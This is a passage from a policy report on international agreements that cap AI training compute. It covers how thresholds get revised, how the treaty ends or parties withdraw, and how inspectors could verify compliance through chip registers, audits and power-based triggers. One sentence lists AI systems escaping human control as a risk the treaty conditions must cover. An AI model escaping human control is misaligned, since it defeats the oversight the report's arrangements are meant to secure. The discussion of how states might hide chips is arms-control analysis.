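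Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, makes a related point about the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol. Governments didn't yet know which limits were appropriate, so they promised to do research and left binding restrictions for later. Ozone depletion was slow enough to allow this. AI advances much faster, so Finke would put restrictions in place at the start and leave only the decision about when to relax them for later.

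Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, and some expected to profit from selling the replacements. AI has no comparable substitute for computation, and a chipmaker would usually gain from a looser limit. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore expect more resistance to each cut and more attempts to influence the experts who measure efficiency.

Majority voting is the hardest part of the Montreal Protocol to copy. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. If an AI treaty counted computing capacity in the same way, the United States could block any change alone, because it has most of the world's capacity. In a council of two, a two-thirds majority would require both members to agree. A larger council could outvote a member, but neither the United States nor China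 is likely to accept that on a matter it considers vital to its security.

### Speed, consent and predictability

The four procedures make different compromises between fast action and the consent of those affected.

| | Who proposes | Who decides | How fast | If nobody agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually three to six months after notification | 10²⁵ FLOP stays |
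| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology | Legislature | Yearly recommendation, no deadline for a decision | 10²⁶ operations stays |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Technical body | US and China by consensus | At once for thirty days in an emergency | The old threshold stays or returns |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Any party, after expert assessments | Parties, by two-thirds vote as a last resort | About a year from proposal to effect | The agreed cuts continue |

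A fast procedure is useful in a treaty against dangerous models, but it makes planning harder for companies, which order chips and start building data centers long before they train a model. If a threshold can change overnight, a company may have to abandon a run that was legal when it began. For ordinary revisions, the treaty could apply the new threshold only to runs that start after a notice period. An emergency change has to cover runs already in progress, because one of them may be the danger.

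Consent also takes time, and some changes need less consent than others. A correction for hardware efficiency only restores the computing power that the parties already agreed to allow, but lowering the limit in response to a new training method changes the agreement, because it takes away computation that a party expected to keep. It would make sense to let the technical body correct for efficiency and require governments to approve other changes to the limit.

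The efficiency correction could take effect unless every council member voted to reject it. The World Trade Organization uses this rule for rulings in trade disputes, which stand unless all members, including the winner, agree to set them aside. If measured efficiency had risen by 40%, the technical body would announce a cut in the cap from 100 MW to 71 MW. Neither government could block the cut alone, so a single veto could no longer keep the cap at 100 MW while chips became more efficient. The treaty would have to specify the number format and the reference chip, because otherwise the technical body could choose between very different corrections.

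A more ambitious rule would make every tightening easier than every loosening. The reasoning is that governments can later correct a threshold that is too strict, though some useful AI would be lost in the meantime, but may not be able to undo the consequences of a dangerous training run. The draft agreement does this to a small extent, since the Director-General can act alone only if inaction poses a security risk, which would rarely justify a looser limit. After thirty days, tightening and loosening both require consensus.

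Going much further could let the side that gains from a strict limit keep a mistaken cut in place indefinitely. A country with fewer chips, for example, might welcome a limit that mainly constrained its rival. Governments that foresaw this would insist on a loose threshold at the start or refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues want careful review because overzealous officials could impose restrictions that cause inconvenience for little benefit.

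A reasonable compromise would be to let emergency cuts last longer than thirty days, perhaps six months, but limit their size and require new evidence before the Director-General could repeat one. Governments would have time to examine the evidence, and a mistaken cut would still expire automatically.

### Who decides when to relax the limits

Most advocates of a cap want it to end or loosen once people know how to develop advanced AI safely. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including nuclear arms treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

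Finke considers an agreement between NATO's members and China that limits the computation in a training run. A new organisation would spend the first five years working out the conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. The organisation would propose the conditions, but they would need the parties' acceptance.

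A council of experts could decide instead. Finke doubts that governments would sign such an agreement, since they might disagree with the experts about which risks matter or how cautious to be. Giving the parties the final decision also protects them from conditions that are too lax or too strict. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems unlikely, the agreement of a chosen group of signatories could be enough.

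If the parties can't agree on any conditions after five years, the plan lets them extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke doesn't specify what happens if they can't agree on that choice either, but a five-year agreement would presumably expire. This is a weakness because a government that wanted the cap to end could then reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Finke recognises a similar problem with any fixed time limit, since developers who expect it to expire can prepare to expand rapidly.

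The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default. It has no expiry date, and its limits stay until the council agrees to change them. That is safer if the danger persists, but one government could keep the cap in place after the danger had passed. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, keeping the limits too long seems the better error to risk. Finke's organisation could reduce that risk by publishing the conditions for relaxing the limits early. A government that still refused to relax them would then have to explain which condition remained unmet.

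These rules bind a government only while it stays in the treaty. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider were catching up, the parties could leave in time to respond. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must disable its large AI clusters or hand them over. This would discourage countries from leaving over a disputed threshold, but a country determined to leave might keep its chips anyway. The draft would then allow the other parties to respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A review body that made frequent, unexpected cuts would provoke a withdrawal sooner than one whose decisions the parties could foresee.

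## Whether an indexed cap can be verified

Each party needs to know whether the others obey the cap. Satellite images and electricity records reveal how large a site is and how much power it draws, but an indexed cap limits how much it can compute. As chips become more efficient, a forbidden amount of computing power fits into a smaller building that uses less electricity, so violations become harder for inspectors to find.

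### The smallest site that outsiders can find

The detection floor is the smallest facility that outside observers can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, for a site that nobody is trying to hide. They expect detection to get much harder below that size.

Their main evidence is cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. A hall with 10,000 H100s needs that equipment but takes up only about 2,000 square meters. A row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container, cooled by the kind of packaged air-conditioning unit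 that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings as data centers. It recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. This is thin evidence for an exact floor because the sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

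Electricity records become less useful at about the same size, because there are more candidate sites. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known crypto-mining sites. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

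Even 10 MW is optimistic in some ways. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, which probably draw more than 10 MW. Epoch AI also finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements, which a government with a secret site would suppress. Analysts may not always be able to pick out even the largest data centers without knowing where to look, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. By December 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

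Deliberate concealment makes the problem worse. A government can generate electricity on site, so that no utility has a record of it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide.

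### What fits under the floor

Suppose chips become five times as efficient as the H100, which would take a little under five years if efficiency grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would then draw about 2 MW, and a site just under 10 MW could hold about 50,000. By Nvidia's specification, 10 MW already supports about 4,000 of its Rubin chips, which count as 35,000 H100-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP).

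The next table shows how much power sites of different sizes would need. The last column uses calculations by Scher and colleagues for 8-bit training at half the rated speed.

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with chips five times as efficient | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 20 MW | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 MW | 1.2 days |
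| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.2 MW | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 0.02 MW | 117 days |

Even without efficiency gains, satellites alone could not enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site with 1,000 H100s is well below the detection floor and can finish the run in under two weeks. Efficiency gains matter more for looser bans, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years for that run, which few governments would consider worthwhile. Five years of efficiency gains would raise the site's capacity to 50,000 H100-equivalents and cut the run to less than eight months, making it practical at a site that outsiders might not notice.

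A government could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centers, each needing about 6 MW. Even if the split made training 30% more expensive, they think a state willing to violate an agreement could easily afford it.

### New chips in an old building

An owner can also increase a site's computing power without construction. Replacing the 10,000 H100s in a 10 MW hall with 4,000 Rubins raises its computing power from 10,000 to about 35,000 H100-equivalents. The power supply and heat output stay the same, and the building looks the same from above. Satellite images show only the outside, which is why the Federation of American Scientists considers them better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site. Electricity records might show that the hall shut down for a few weeks, but not why.

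Outside estimates of a site's computing power therefore depend on a guess about its chips. Epoch AI estimates a site's electrical power from the number and size of its cooling units, and thinks the result is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It then usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying shortly before the site opened. A wrong guess about the chips can cause a much larger error than the power estimate does, since, on the figures above, Rubins do about 3.5 times as much 8-bit computation per megawatt as H100s. If the owner later replaced the chips, the estimate would be wrong until somebody reported the change.

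Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computer equipment in September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. An inspector who measured only electricity use would see a 1.7-fold increase, while computing power rose 4.5-fold.

### What inspectors would have to count

To check a limit set in H100-equivalents, inspectors need to know how many chips of each model a site holds and how many H100s each model counts as. The chip register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would record the number of chips. The draft doesn't provide for certified performance ratings, so the parties would have to add a table of ratings and let a review body update it.

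On site, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, and cameras would show whether any chips were later removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) also suggests checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities.

Owners could leave chips off the register, so inspectors need a second set of records from the factories. Under the draft, monitoring covers the production of memory and processors, then testing, packaging and assembly. Each stage uses the output of the one before, so inspectors can compare the totals. A Rubin contains eight stacks of memory. If memory makers shipped 80,000 stacks for Rubins and the packaging plant reported 9,000 finished chips, then 8,000 stacks would be missing, enough for another 1,000 chips. The plant could claim that the missing stacks were defective,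 so inspectors would have to see the scrap. The draft has a similar rule for finished chips, which count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving a chip, and inspectors could watch the transfer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every company in the supply chain a reason to check its customers.

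Following every chip through the market is harder, because some buyers deal with Nvidia directly while others go through server makers, distributors and resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls tracing every chip infeasible and proposes that auditors follow a random sample through contracts, shipping records and the receiving site's own records. Belfield also thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a leading training run needs so many chips.

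That is right for large diversions but not for small ones. If a party diverted 10,000 chips out of a million, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if it diverted only 17 H100s, just enough to exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the chance would be about 0.5%. Auditors would have to trace about 160,000 chips to raise it to 95%. Detecting clusters that small would depend mostly on informants and reports from sellers.

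The register would also be incomplete from the start, because companies sold millions of chips before anyone tracked them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest but still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A government that had all of those could fill 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

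However, hidden chips don't become more efficient. A secret hall of H100s will need as much electricity in five years as it does today, so it won't become harder to find. Efficiency gains lower the power use of hidden sites only if new chips can reach them. If the parties track production well enough to prevent that, they need to detect hidden sites from outside mainly to find chips that existed when the treaty began. Those chips would gradually wear out, though better training methods would let their owners do more with them in the meantime.

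Tracking production therefore matters more than finding buildings. Scher and Thiergart reach the same conclusion, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that a register without routine audits could become symbolic because factories produce millions of AI chips a year, the chips are easy to carry, and many have ordinary civilian uses.

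### Hard cases

The treaty could give a custom chip without published specifications a high provisional rating. Counting custom chips is easier than rating them, because most come from the same factories as Nvidia's and use the same kinds of memory. Verification would be harder in a country that designs, manufactures and uses its own chips, as China increasingly does. No foreign supplier would have records to compare with the government's, so the other parties would need their own inspectors in the country's factories.

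**Mixed fleets.** Google's Omaha site probably has four models of TPU. Adding up their ratings is simple if the register is accurate, but a few false entries can have a large effect. If 125 of a site's 10,000 declared H100s are really Rubins, only 1.25% of the entries are false, but the site has almost 10% more computing power than it declared. A random check of about 240 chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one Rubin. Inspectors would probably notice sooner, since a rack of Rubins looks very different from a server with eight H100s.

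If an owner used software to slow 10,000 H100s to the speed of the H20, the chips would count as only 1,500 H100-equivalents until somebody removed the restriction. The draft lets its technical body restrict chips' speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision, mainly to prevent forbidden training. Those restrictions could be useful, but a treaty should still count each chip at its full speed unless the maker has permanently disabled part of the circuit.

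A meter inside each chip might eventually allow more flexibility. H100s already have counters that record operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them too easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread enough.

**Consumer processors.** Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming chips from their analysis. Scher and Thiergart worry that people could pool them for AI training, as cryptocurrency miners have done with other hardware, though they think informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice a very large pool. The draft covers any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and its notes suggest monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. That affects few private buyers today, but once a single gaming chip is as fast as an H100,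 the rule would start to cover ordinary shoppers, and registering them would seriously intrude on their privacy. Monitoring only bulk purchases would be better, even though someone could then build a small cluster from many separate purchases.

### Power as the trigger, computation as the limit

A treaty could use power draw to decide which sites to inspect and H100-equivalents to decide whether they comply. Under this dual limit, any site that draws more than a set number of megawatts must admit inspectors, who then add up its H100-equivalents. Exceeding the power threshold is not itself a violation. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for finding undeclared chips, with inspectors visiting any facility that uses an unusual amount of power, including aluminum smelters.

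The table compares a dual limit with either measure alone. It assumes a limit of 10 MW or 10,000 H100-equivalents per site. It also assumes that if there is only an H100-equivalent limit, inspectors rely on the register and can't demand entry to undeclared sites.

| Site | 10 MW limit alone | 10,000 H100-equivalent limit alone | Dual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW of ordinary servers, no AI chips | Violation | Complies | Inspectors visit and clear it |
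| 9 MW of Rubins (about 32,000 H100-equivalents), declared | Complies | Violation, found in the register | Violation, found in the register |
| 9 MW of Rubins, undeclared | Complies | Violation, found only if chip records or an informant reveal it | Same |
| 30 MW of Rubins (about 106,000), undeclared | Violation, probably visible from above | Violation, but inspectors have no right to enter | Power use gets inspectors in, and the chip count proves the violation |

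A power trigger only has to show that something is wrong, and aerial photographs can do this without revealing anything about the chips inside a data center. In April 2025, they showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although its local permits covered only 15. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

The number of inspections seems manageable. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW is probably too low, but the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Inspectors might find no AI chips at most sites, since other work accounted for more than 80% of data centers' electricity in 2024, though that share has probably fallen. Some data centers run classified government networks, and Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections there. Inspectors could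 clear such a site by confirming that it had no large group of AI chips, without seeing what its computers were doing.

The trigger is also a physical limit, so sites below it can do more computing as chips improve. Lowering it from 10 MW to 2 MW would offset a fivefold gain in efficiency, but inspectors would have many more buildings to visit, and satellites might not reveal undeclared ones. The parties could instead leave the trigger near the detection floor and require owners to declare smaller sites based on their H100-equivalents. Inspectors would rely on chip records for these smaller sites, but would have the right to visit any building where the records or an informant gave them reason to suspect hidden chips.

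A dual limit therefore still depends on tracking chip production. Without that tracking, a government could keep undeclared sites just below the trigger, fit them with each new generation of chips, and gain computing power almost as fast as it would under a fixed cap in megawatts.
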